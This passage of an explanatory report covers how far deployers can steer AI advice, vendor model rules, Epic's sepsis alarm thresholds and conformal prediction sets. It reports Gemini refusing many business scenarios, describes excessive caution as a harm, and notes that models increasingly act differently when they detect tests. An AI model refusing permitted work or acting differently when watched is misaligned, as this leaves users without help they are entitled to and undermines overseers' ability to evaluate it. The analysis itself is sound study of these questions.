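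The cautious option was also always labelled B, so a model's bias toward one letter could have affected the results. The trained Llama model had learned to follow instructions as well as to behave safely, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. The base model isn't a realistic alternative, because it sometimes failed to answer in the required form and Park kept sampling until the model had produced 50 valid answers.

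### When advice should resist pressure

A safeguard would be of little use if users could get past it by mentioning shareholders. In the food-safety scenario, none of the three messages contains any information about the contamination. Bankruptcy makes a halt more costly for the company but doesn't make the food any safer, so an adviser who still recommends a halt may be right. Other scenarios offer options that a responsible adviser would rarely support, such as giving stakeholders "an artificially precise forecast" or selling elderly customers more add-ons they don't need.

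The study measures how often advice changes but has no standard for when it should change. A better test of targeted control would compare relevant and irrelevant changes to the same question. One version of the food example could add that a second laboratory had traced the high readings to a faulty instrument, and another version could add that shareholders want lower costs. A good adviser would drop the recommendation to halt in the first case and keep it in the second.

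Suppose a company tries 40 such pairs on three models.

| | Reversals after a relevant new fact | Reversals after irrelevant pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive to reasons | 36 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Rigid | 2 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Compliant | 36 of 40 | 36 of 40 |

If the company used only irrelevant pressure, the first two models would both have a reversal rate of 5%, even though the first is a far better adviser. Claude's rate of 1.7% has the same two possible interpretations.

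Claude reversed its recommendation in only one scenario, about whether to give long-term contractors employee status and benefits. It recommended this in every neutral trial and in none of the crisis trials, which is reasonable because a company close to bankruptcy may be unable to pay for the benefits. But in another scenario, it kept recommending that the company replace a supplier with a more expensive one, although the current supplier met its country's legal requirements. This looks more like rigidity, because the threat of bankruptcy matters there too. GPT-5 mini was more flexible, though its changes were not always justified. It recommended reopening a promotion process that had a one-sided shortlist in every neutral trial and never in the crisis, even though doing so costs little.

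Park deliberately kept the prompts simple. All models received the same system prompt, which told them to act as a business adviser and answer with a single letter. Park applied pressure only through the question and did not vary the organisation's own instructions, the second level of control. The theory assumes that those instructions cannot widen the feasible set, but the study did not test this. A one-letter answer also leaves no room for "halt, unless a repeat test is clean", which may be the advice a manager needs most. The commercial models were small and their vendors have since replaced them, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current products.

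### Whose interests come first

In a second experiment, Park examined the priorities behind the advice. The two Llama models ranked shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability in eight decisions, such as where to cut costs or whether to relocate a factory. Each model ranked them 50 times per decision, in response to one request from each group.

The base model put shareholders first in 69% of rankings and customers first in 8%. After training, it put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%. A user who switched between the two versions would get advice based on different priorities, perhaps without noticing.

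Training changed which group came first but barely made the rankings more balanced. Park gave each group points for its rank, converted the points into weights and added up how far the weights were from equal. The total fell from 0.316 before training to 0.300 after. Both totals are high partly because a ranking allows no ties. A model that gave the same ranking every time would score 0.40, the maximum.

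Park concludes that neither model can easily be made to give balanced advice, but the paper's formula supports this less strongly than Park suggests. The minimum budget for reaching equal weights is half the square of the imbalance, or about 0.045 nats for the trained model. Reversing a 90% default takes at least 11 times as much. The budget actually needed for equal weights could be larger, because the formula gives only a lower bound, but Park never told the models to put employees first or to treat all groups equally. The experiment therefore shows that training changes the default priorities, but not whether a company could change them back with one sentence in the system prompt.

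### What vendors let customers change

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, describes a similar order of authority. Within Anthropic's policies, a deployer can adjust or restrict the model's defaults and can let users make changes, but only changes the deployer could make itself. The model should follow an unusual instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it, but the more harmful an instruction could be, the more context the model needs before following it.

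In one of the document's examples, a user claims to be a nurse and asks about medications and potential overdoses. The model cannot check the claim, so how it should respond depends largely on what the deployer has told it.

| Deployer's instructions | Intended response |
|---|---|
| None | Answer clearly, perhaps with advice to take care over doses |
| The model is working with intensive-care teams | Be more willing to answer |
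| Treat every user as an anonymous member of the public | Be more cautious and probably decline |
| The model handles customer service for a non-medical business | Hesitate and suggest better resources |

A hospital can change the model's answers for its intensive-care staff without changing them for the public. Some protections remain whatever the deployer wants. By default, the model should always tell users what it cannot help with and refer them to emergency services when a life is at risk.

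The nurse example concerns who may receive which information. It is harder to predict from the rules what a customer can change in Park's scenarios, which concern how much weight to give to cost and to caution. If the food company instructed the model to favour continued production while contamination stayed within legal limits, the instruction would have a plausible business reason but also some potential for harm. The company would have to test whether the model follows it.

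OpenAI has a comparable arrangement. It announced a new version of its rules on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. A new subsection explains how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want, which could help a manager whose reasons are not stated in the question.

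A vendor's published rules do not prove how its models behave. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (KIberblick, 2026), an article on a German AI news site, quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, compared the old and new versions of the Model Spec in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Management trade-offs are often difficult cases, and he complained that many of the new examples offer little guidance on such cases because their answers are obvious.

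Vendors also control how customers may use their products. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November 2026, sets separate requirements for uses with an elevated risk of harm to individuals. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the new version clarifies these requirements in areas such as health and finance. The company's products also include real-time safeguards that can block an output. These measures place duties or limits on the customer without giving it any additional way to adjust the advice.

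### Refusals and over-caution

Park originally planned to include Google's Gemini but left it out because it refused to answer a substantial portion of the scenarios. Refusal is the strictest limit on advice, so the results for commercial models, which cover only models that answered, may understate how much safeguards restrict advice across the market.

Refusing can also do harm. A nurse who gets no answer about a possible overdose loses time, and a manager who gets only warnings may stop asking. Anthropic's constitution lists poor answers to medical, legal or financial questions "out of excessive caution" as a failure. The document, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, calls the risk of too much caution "just as real" as the risk of harm or dishonesty.

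This is an aim, and a hospital can't learn from it how often the model refuses to help its nurses. To find out, the hospital would have to collect questions from its own staff and count how many the model refuses or answers too vaguely to be useful. It would also have to count harmful answers, because a vendor can reduce refusals by making the model less careful.

Safeguards in general-purpose models are hard to get right because the vendor doesn't know who will use the model or for what. A default that protects an anonymous user at risk may hinder an intensive-care nurse. Established risk management starts from a product's intended use, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing AI standards mostly address systems with a narrow purpose. Methods for anticipating misuse are also immature, especially for models whose abilities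 depend on the prompt and the tools connected to them.

Testing before release is also becoming less reliable. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. A model that resists pressure in an artificial two-option question may respond differently to a manager making a decision about a real factory.

### Changing the advice or overruling it

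A manager who cannot change a model's recommendation can still reject it. At the food company, the manager can keep the production line running even if the model recommends halting it. Rigid advice is therefore less dangerous in decision support than in a system that acts by itself, and a rigid recommendation to halt may even keep a manager under pressure from making a bad decision.

But because an override doesn't change the model, the manager may have to reject the same advice every week, each time leaving a record of ignoring a safety recommendation. Park also describes a hypothetical organisation with a legal duty to allocate scarce medical resources by clinical criteria. If the vendor's training against discrimination prevents the model from endorsing those criteria, the organisation can accept the limit, change vendors or stop using AI for the decision. This is a better argument for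 targeted control than any of the commercial pressures in the experiments, because the organisation would be right to disagree with the model.

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can also retrain it, which gives the company control of the first level. But the company then needs the skill to do this without removing safeguards it still wants, and it may take on a provider's legal duties.

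A simpler approach is for the manager to ask for the best case for each option, the likely costs and the test results that would justify continuing, rather than a verdict. Park's one-letter format cannot show how well the models would do this. The value of the answer depends largely on whether the model can fairly present an option it would recommend against. Under Anthropic's rules, a model that withholds part of its help should say so instead of quietly giving a worse answer. If it follows that rule, the manager at least knows when to look for advice elsewhere.

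Park also suspects that organisations may come to prefer rigid advice. Disputes over safety and cost are unpleasant, and managers can use a model that always gives the same answer to settle them without anyone taking responsibility. They might then hand over the decisions in which the vendor's values matter most, and gradually lose the ability to settle such disputes themselves. Park offers no data on this, but a company could watch for it by recording which decisions it sends to the model and how often anyone disagrees with the answer.

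## A hospital sepsis alarm: choosing a threshold by weighing benefit against harm

Each health system that uses the Epic Sepsis Model chooses the score at which the alarm sounds, whereas a manager who asks a commercial language model for advice cannot set how much evidence of danger it takes to change the recommendation. To choose a good score, a hospital has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to catch one more case of sepsis.

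Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early antibiotics and fluids improve the chance of survival, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, are also common in patients without sepsis.

### How the alarm works

The sepsis model runs inside Epic Systems' electronic health record software. Every 15 minutes it gives each adult patient a score from 0 to 100, based on data such as age, diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory results and medication. When the score reaches a cut-off, an alert prompts staff to consider treatment for sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic recommended a cut-off of 25 for initial evaluation, but that health systems choose their own after testing the model on local patients.

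A higher score means a higher risk, but the score is not a probability. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that a patient with a score of 60 does not have a 60% chance of sepsis.

Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. In 2021 a University of Michigan team led by Andrew Wong published an external validation, an independent test on patients the developer had not used. The team examined 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, of which 7% involved sepsis. At a cut-off of 6, the alarm flagged 18% of all stays. Its sensitivity (the share of sepsis cases it flagged) was 33%, and its specificity (the share of other patients it did not flag) was 83%. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis.

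Many of those alerts gave staff no new information. Only 183 of the patients the alarm flagged, about one in 38, had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics.

The team also measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had defined the onset of sepsis as the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The developers had therefore trained the model to predict which cases clinicians would recognise, and when.

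### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 still used the original. The largest evaluation, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had retrained the model. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers found the cut-off at each one that gave a sensitivity of 60%.

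| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Cut-off for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases without a usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site. At the same sensitivity, only 7% to 14% of the patients flagged by the old version had sepsis. But a hospital that copied another's cut-off could get an alarm that behaved very differently, since a score of 14 at Michigan corresponded to a score of 37 at Emory.

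The model is unreliable in the first hour until a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. With those patients included, the alarm at Michigan caught about 42% of sepsis cases instead of 60% (last row of the table).

### The threshold rule

Suppose a patient has a probability *p* of sepsis, and staff must decide whether to respond. Let *B* be the benefit of responding to a patient who needs it, and *H* the harm of responding to one who doesn't. On average, responding gains *pB* and costs (1 − *p*)*H*. It is worthwhile when the gain is larger than the cost, which means

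*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, *t*. If a needed response does nine times as much good as an unneeded one does harm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. A hospital that adopts this threshold accepts nine false alerts for each case it catches. At 5% it accepts 19, and at 15% fewer than six.

The right threshold depends on how staff respond to the alarm. If a nurse spends ten minutes checking the patient, *H* is small and a low threshold makes sense. Strong antibiotics can cause side effects and encourage resistant bacteria, so they need a higher threshold. A hospital could therefore use a 5% threshold for sending a nurse and leave the decision about antibiotics to a doctor who has examined the patient.

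*B* is harder to estimate. It is close to zero if staff have already started treatment, and nobody has shown in a randomised trial how much the revised model's alerts help other patients. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting better outcomes with Epic's model. In that study, the odds of death from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts, but sepsis was identified from billing codes, and staff may have started to record milder cases. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* reports mortality of 1.21% after a sepsis model went live, compared with an estimated 1.82% without it. This study also compared different periods, so other changes in care could explain part of the difference.

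### Net benefit for 1,000 patients

The threshold rule concerns one patient. To judge an alarm over many patients, a hospital can add up the good and the harm. With *TP* true positives (flagged patients who have sepsis) and *FP* false positives (flagged patients who don't), the total is *TP* × *B* − *FP* × *H*. Dividing by *B* and by the number of patients, *n*, gives the net benefit:

net benefit = *TP*/*n* − (*FP*/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

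The factor *t*/(1 − *t*) equals *H*/*B*, the harm of one false alert measured in caught cases. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares it to the exchange rate a trader needs to subtract costs in euros from income in dollars. A net benefit of 0.01 is worth as much as catching 10 cases per 1,000 patients with no false alerts.

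Dutta and colleagues ran the revised model for 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in and around Boston, without showing its scores to staff. Of every 1,000 patients, 29 had sepsis. A cut-off of 9 caught 82% of the patients with sepsis, and 11.4% of flagged patients had it. A higher cut-off caught 60%, and 20% of flagged patients had sepsis. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 patients, calculated from these results.

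| Strategy | Sepsis patients flagged | Others flagged | *t* = 5% | *t* = 10% | *t* = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, cut-off 9 | 24 | 187 | 14.3 | 3.4 | −8.9 |
| Alarm, higher cut-off | 18 | 71 | 13.9 | 9.8 | 5.2 |
| Respond to everyone | 29 | 971 | −21.7 | −78.5 | −141.9 |
| Respond to no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 10%, each false alert counts as one ninth of a caught case. The 187 false alerts at a cut-off of 9 therefore cancel out almost 21 of the 24 cases caught. At a threshold of 15%, they outweigh all 24, and the hospital would do better to switch the alarm off than to keep the cut-off at 9.

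An alarm does more harm than good when the threshold exceeds the share of flagged patients who have sepsis. This happens above 11.4% for the cut-off of 9 and above 20% for the higher cut-off. Responding to every patient is better than using the cut-off of 9 only if catching one case is worth accepting more than about 150 false alerts.

A setting with a positive net benefit can still be worse than another setting. Lowering the cut-off from the higher setting to 9 adds about 123 alerts per 1,000 patients, and fewer than seven of these are for patients who have sepsis. The extra alerts are worthwhile only at thresholds below about 5.3%. At a threshold of 10%, they do more harm than good, although the alarm as a whole still has a positive net benefit.

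Applied to the 2021 results, the same calculation gives the original model a net benefit per 1,000 patients of 13.5 at a threshold of 5%, 4.2 at 10% and −6.2 at 15%. At 5%, responding to every patient without using the alarm would have scored higher, at 17.2. The alarm was better than both responding to everyone and responding to no one only at thresholds between about 5.4% and 12%.

Decision curve analysis repeats this comparison over a range of thresholds and plots the results. Vickers and colleagues recommend a model if it has the highest net benefit across the whole range that reasonable people might choose. In the Boston example, the higher cut-off is the best of the four strategies for anyone who thinks catching one case is worth between 4 and 17 false alerts, so people can agree on that cut-off even if they disagree about the exact number within that range.

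### What a vendor's accuracy figure leaves out

The value of an alert depends on how common sepsis is, but vendors usually report an AUC, which does not. The AUC was higher at MetroHealth than in Oregon, but a smaller share of MetroHealth's alerts were real because sepsis was less than a third as common there. If the Oregon alarm kept its sensitivity and specificity at a hospital where 2% of patients had sepsis, only 9% of flagged patients would have it. At a threshold of 10%, the alarm does a lot of good in Oregon but would do slight harm at that hospital.

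The count of sepsis cases also depends on the definition. Dutta and colleagues tested the same scores against three official definitions and found sepsis in 1.2% to 2.9% of visits. At a balanced cut-off, the share of alerts that were real ranged from 5.9% to 11.4%. The definition with the highest AUC, 0.94, did not have the highest share of real alerts.

Calibration is the match between predicted and actual risk. If 100 patients each have a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 should develop sepsis. Vickers and colleagues show why an AUC cannot detect poor calibration. If a developer divided every prediction by ten, the ranking of patients and the AUC would stay the same, but a patient with a 40% risk would appear to have a 4% risk and might go untreated. In Boston, the model's score, read as a percentage, differed from the actual risk by about 5 percentage points on average, which is large when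 only 2.9% of patients have sepsis. To apply a threshold of 10%, a hospital has to find the score at which about one in ten of its own past patients later developed sepsis.

An accuracy figure also leaves out staff time. If each alert takes a nurse ten minutes, the cut-off of 9 in Boston would require 35 hours per 1,000 patients and the higher cut-off 15 hours. The lower cut-off would catch fewer than seven more cases for the extra 20 hours, or about three hours per additional case. Whether that time is well spent depends on what else the nurse would do with it.

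In a 2026 statement reported by the health-technology journalist Vaidya, Epic said it advises customers to validate models locally and that retraining addresses differences between sites. Retraining helps the model rank local patients, but it can't determine how much weight a hospital should give to the harm of a false alert.

### Who should set the threshold

Vickers and colleagues treat the threshold as a preference that varies between doctors and patients. This works well for a cancer biopsy because the patient and doctor can discuss it first. A sepsis alarm sounds before any such discussion, and false alerts take nurses' time away from other patients. If each nurse could choose a threshold, a patient's protection would depend on which nurse was on duty.

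A hospital committee is therefore better placed to set the cut-off. It should include the nurses and doctors who answer the alerts, and ideally patients, and it should record how many false alerts it accepts per sepsis case and why. ISO 14971 requires device manufacturers to weigh benefit against risk, and this record makes the committee's own weighing explicit. The bedside clinician should still decide what to do for the individual patient, who may be frail, allergic to an antibiotic or already under treatment.

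If no one explicitly weighs benefit against harm, the statistical method used to choose the cut-off may fix that trade-off without anyone noticing. Boston's cut-off of 9 came from the Youden index, which selects the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. That sum ranks cut-offs in the same order as net benefit when the threshold probability equals the share of patients with the disease. In Boston that share was 2.9%, so the "balanced" setting implied that one caught case was worth 33 false alerts. A committee might accept that trade-off, but it should do so knowingly.

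The committee can also set different cut-offs for different places and people. For patients admitted to hospital through the emergency department, the balanced cut-off was 18 instead of 9. In 2021 Epic said that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Tuttle and colleagues found that, at a cut-off of 25, the alarm caught 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69 but only 35% in those under 34. Flagged patients in the younger group were also more likely to have sepsis (23% against 14%), which suggests that a lower cut-off for them might be worthwhile. The younger group had only 54 cases, so a hospital should check this on its own data first.

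### Alert fatigue

Net benefit assumes that every false alert does the same harm and that staff respond to every alert. In practice, people who receive many false alerts start to ignore alerts, including real ones. This alert fatigue is a common cause of under-reliance.

The share of alerts that staff respond to can change which cut-off is best. At a threshold of 5%, the two Boston cut-offs had almost the same net benefit, 14.3 for the lower and 13.9 for the higher. Suppose that staff respond to 90% of alerts at the higher cut-off but only 70% at the lower one, which produces more than twice as many. The net benefit then falls to 12.5 for the higher cut-off and 10.0 for the lower one, even if the ignored alerts take no time.

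Counting patients also understates how many alerts staff see, because one patient can trigger several. Tuttle and colleagues measured this at three Boston-area hospitals, using a version of the model without local retraining. Counted by patient, there were six false alerts for each true one. When they instead checked each hour whether an alert was followed by sepsis within eight hours, there were 24 false alerts for each true one, and the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. The usual method overstates the model's performance partly because it uses a sepsis patient's highest score from the hours just before onset and leaves out earlier false alarms.

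Hospitals often mute an alarm for some hours after it sounds. Wong and colleagues estimated that muting for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts without making the remaining ones more accurate. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, this muting lowered the AUC to 0.53, little better than chance, probably because early false alerts silenced later correct ones. The AUC does not measure whether staff kept watching the patient after the first alert, so muting may do less damage than this result suggests. Wong and colleagues also recommend a quick check by a nurse or a team discussion to sort real alerts from false ones.

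### Monitoring after installation

An alarm can get worse after a hospital installs it, because patients, treatments and record-keeping change. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC for each week of their study and found no decline over almost six months. This check is useful, but it would not detect a loss of calibration, and six months is short compared with the years a hospital may keep the model.

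A decline in sensitivity is hard to see when there are few cases each month. A hospital with 1,000 visits a month and Boston's rate of sepsis has about 29 cases a month. If the true sensitivity is 60%, chance alone could produce a monthly figure between about 42% and 78%. A full year of data narrows the range to 55% to 65%. The share of patients flagged is much steadier, so a sudden change in it can give an earlier warning of a problem, such as a laboratory starting to record a result in different units.

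The alarm also affects the data that hospitals use to judge it. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a doubtful alert that prompts those orders can be counted as correct. Early treatment can also prevent organ damage, which makes a useful alert look false. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change after the new model replaced the old one, which makes a large distortion less likely, but they note that there is no standard solution. Running a model silently before installation avoids the problem and gives the hospital a baseline for later comparison.

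### The FDA's test of independent review

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision-support software as medical devices. By law, software is exempt if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that the software must be intended to let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. FDA's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), recommends that developers describe in plain language the inputs, the method, the data behind it and the validation results. It also recommends that the software show relevant facts about the patient and identify any missing data.

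A sepsis alarm fails this test no matter how well the developer explains it. The FDA reasons that clinicians making urgent decisions are unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice, and that time pressure increases automation bias. The FDA cites only a 2004 conference paper for the effect of time pressure. One of the guidance's examples of a medical device is software that detects a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a health professional.

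The boundary between urgent and non-urgent decisions is unclear. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA again left "time critical" undefined. An example in the FDA's March town hall, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), partly clarifies the boundary. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease may escape enforcement, but the same software fails the fourth criterion if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours.

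The criterion concerns whether a clinician can review the basis of the advice, not whether the alarm's threshold is a good one. A nurse could understand every input behind a score and still receive 20 false alerts for each real one. A nurse who cannot follow how the model produced the score can still get evidence independent of the model by examining the patient, taking a temperature and ordering a blood test.

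## Prediction sets: advice given as a shortlist instead of one answer

A sepsis alarm gives a yes-or-no answer, so a hospital can adjust it by moving one cut-off. A diagnosis usually has more than two possible answers, and software that names only the most likely one can hide dangerous alternatives. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) gives an invented example of a patient with chest discomfort. The software gives acid reflux a probability of 52%, muscle or joint pain 18%, acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or a threatened one) 18%, a blood clot in the lung 8% and a tear in the aorta 4%. A doctor who sees only "reflux" would not know that the three dangerous causes have a combined probability of 30%.

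A prediction set is a shortlist of possible answers from which the overseer chooses. Conformal prediction builds these lists so that they leave out the right answer no more often than a chosen error rate. The lists are short when the software's uncertainty is low and longer when it is high.

### How the list is built

The developer starts with past cases that have known answers and were not used to train the model. Each case gets a score, which in the simplest version is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the true answer. If a past patient had a clot in the lung and the model assigned that diagnosis a probability of 30%, the score is 0.70. A high score means the model assigned the true answer a low probability.

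With *n* past cases and a chosen error rate *α*, the cut-off is the *k*-th smallest score, where

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. For 99 past cases and an error rate of 10%, *k* is 100 × 0.9, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. For a new patient, the software scores every possible answer in the same way and lists those at or below the cut-off.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the list contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. For the patient with chest discomfort, these are reflux, muscle or joint pain, and acute coronary syndrome.

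*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 past ones, the score of the patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score is no higher than the cut-off in 90 of those places, so the list has a 90% chance of including the true diagnosis. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, though a poor model produces longer lists.

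### What the error rate covers

The 10% is an average over similar patients. It does not mean that this patient's list has a 90% chance of containing the right diagnosis, but Hullman and colleagues found medical papers that describe such lists as "personalized". The 10% also does not hold for every subgroup. If the list contains the right answer for 95% of 800 younger patients and 70% of 200 older ones, the overall rate is still 90%. A developer can set a separate cut-off for each group, but needs enough past cases from each.

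The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of past cases the developer might have collected, but a hospital has only one such set. With 99 past cases, the rate at which its lists contain the right answer could plausibly be from 83% to 95%. With 999, the range narrows to about 88% to 92%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) therefore concludes that the method is valuable when there are enough past cases. The guarantee no longer applies if the population changes, for example because the hospital buys a new scanner.

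All misses also count equally, however dangerous the missed condition is. The list for the patient with chest discomfort leaves out a tear in the aorta, which is the least likely of the five causes but by far the deadliest. In the example, half of patients with such a tear die or suffer cardiac arrest within 30 days.

### Shortlists tested on people

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with 450 members of the public. Each participant did one of three tasks without help, with the model's top three answers, or with a conformal list. The researchers set both kinds of list to contain the right answer about equally often.

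| | Objects in photographs | Emotions in online comments | Types of proper name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Average length of conformal list | 1.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Right answer on the conformal list | 94% | 92% | 98% |
| Accuracy of the model's top answer | 83% | 67% | 91% |
| People with conformal lists beat the model alone | Yes | No | No |

In all three tasks, people with conformal lists were more accurate than people without help and people with fixed lists of three. In the emotion task, they got 59.1% right, compared with 55.4% for fixed lists. Shorter lists helped more. When the researchers repeated this task with new participants and slightly longer conformal lists, accuracy fell to 56.9%.

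The trial did not include a group that saw only the model's top answer, so it cannot show whether a shortlist is better than a single answer. In two tasks, people would have done better by always accepting the model's top answer. The gain from conformal lists was largest when the list had one item. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from knowing when to trust a single answer.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a second set of experiments, which found that lists can help some groups more than others. Making the lists equally likely to contain the right answer for every group increased the disparity, while making them equally long reduced it. A likely reason is that groups that are harder for the model to predict need longer lists to include the right answer as often, and longer lists are less helpful.

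### What is known about professionals

Doctors and nurses have used shortlists, but few studies have isolated the effect of the list. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) cites a 2021 study of a Google tool that lists possible skin conditions. Doctors and nurses who used the tool improved their diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases. This result does not show how much of the improvement came from seeing a list instead of one answer. Hullman and colleagues describe interviews in which clinicians said they would use lists to rule out conditions that make a treatment risky and to identify patients who should stay in hospital.

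Other recent medical studies tested the lists without testing the people who would use them. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of cancer classification, the list contained the right answer in 79.7% of the cases where the model's top answer was wrong. This figure is hard to interpret without the length of the lists, because a list of every possible answer would score 100%. In one breast cancer case from the study, the list left the patient's HER2 protein status open, which would prompt further tests before treatment. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared lists with the sets of labels that experts had given to the same images of cervical cells, and the two matched exactly only about a third of the time.

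One alternative to a prediction set is a single answer with an uncertainty score. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw such scores while judging images of blood cells, but still agreed with the model in 12 of the 30 responses where it was wrong. A larger study of 259 clinicians, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), instead tested deferral, in which the AI withholds some of its advice.

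### Forcing people to choose from the list

In the trial by Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, people could ignore the list, and they did so about as often as it was wrong, but not necessarily in the same cases. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested whether people do better when they must choose from the list.

In the study, 2,751 people gave 194,407 answers, sorting deliberately blurred and distorted images into 16 categories, such as bear, clock and truck. Some participants had to choose from the model's shortlist, while others could also select "Other" and answer outside it. Without help, people were right 76.0% of the time, and the model's top answer was right 84.8% of the time. People who had to choose from the shortlist were more accurate than people who could answer outside it, at every error rate that gave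 competitive results.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain this by counting two kinds of case among people who were allowed to choose answers outside the list. There were fewer cases in which the list omitted the right answer and the person found it than cases in which the list included the right answer and the person chose a wrong one. This explanation is incomplete because the second count includes people who chose a wrong answer from the list, which a binding list would not have prevented. The direct comparison of accuracy is stronger evidence.

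The participants were not experts, and they had no information about the images that the model lacked. A doctor, however, may know from talking to a patient that the right diagnosis is missing from the list. Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, extend the approach to several people by using the list to choose whose answers to count. They tested this only in simulations that used recorded answers to image tasks.

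### Limiting counterfactual harm

A binding list can raise average accuracy and still make some decisions worse. If it leaves out the right answer, a person who would have found that answer alone is certain to fail. Straitouri and colleagues use the term "counterfactual harm" for cases where a person would have been right without the system but is wrong with it. A developer can look for such cases by having people decide alone first, then checking whether the list would have left out their correct answers.

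| | Right answer on the list | Right answer not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone is right | 740 | 20 |
| Person alone is wrong | 210 | 30 |

Without the list, people make the right decision 76% of the time. If the list helps them correct 130 of the 210 errors in the bottom left cell and does not mislead anyone whose right answer is on it, accuracy rises to 87%. That figure already includes the 20 correct decisions that the list turns into errors, which make the rate of counterfactual harm 2%.

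The developer can estimate this rate before anyone uses the system, with only the answers people gave on their own. For each possible cut-off, the developer counts the past cases in which the person was right and the list would have left out the right answer. If there are *K* such cases among *n*, the cut-off is acceptable when

(*K* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ the chosen limit on harm.

With 99 past cases and a limit of 5%, up to four harmful cases are acceptable. With a limit of 1%, none are. If more cases than that are harmful, the developer makes the lists longer.

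The method assumes that a person who picks the right answer from a long list would also pick it from a shorter list that still contains it. This may be false, since a doctor who would correctly diagnose reflux from a long list might choose a heart problem instead if the list showed only those two. No experiment can verify the assumption, because nobody can make the same decision afresh with both lists.

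A weaker assumption is that people on average do at least as well with the shorter list. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested this on their images and found support for it, except on the easiest ones. But under this assumption, the rate of harm can only be narrowed to a range. In the table, the lower end is the 20 cases where harm is certain, or 2%. The upper end adds all 210 cases in which the person was wrong alone and the right answer was on the list, for a total of 23%. A 5% limit, which would be met under the first assumption, is therefore not guaranteed under this one.

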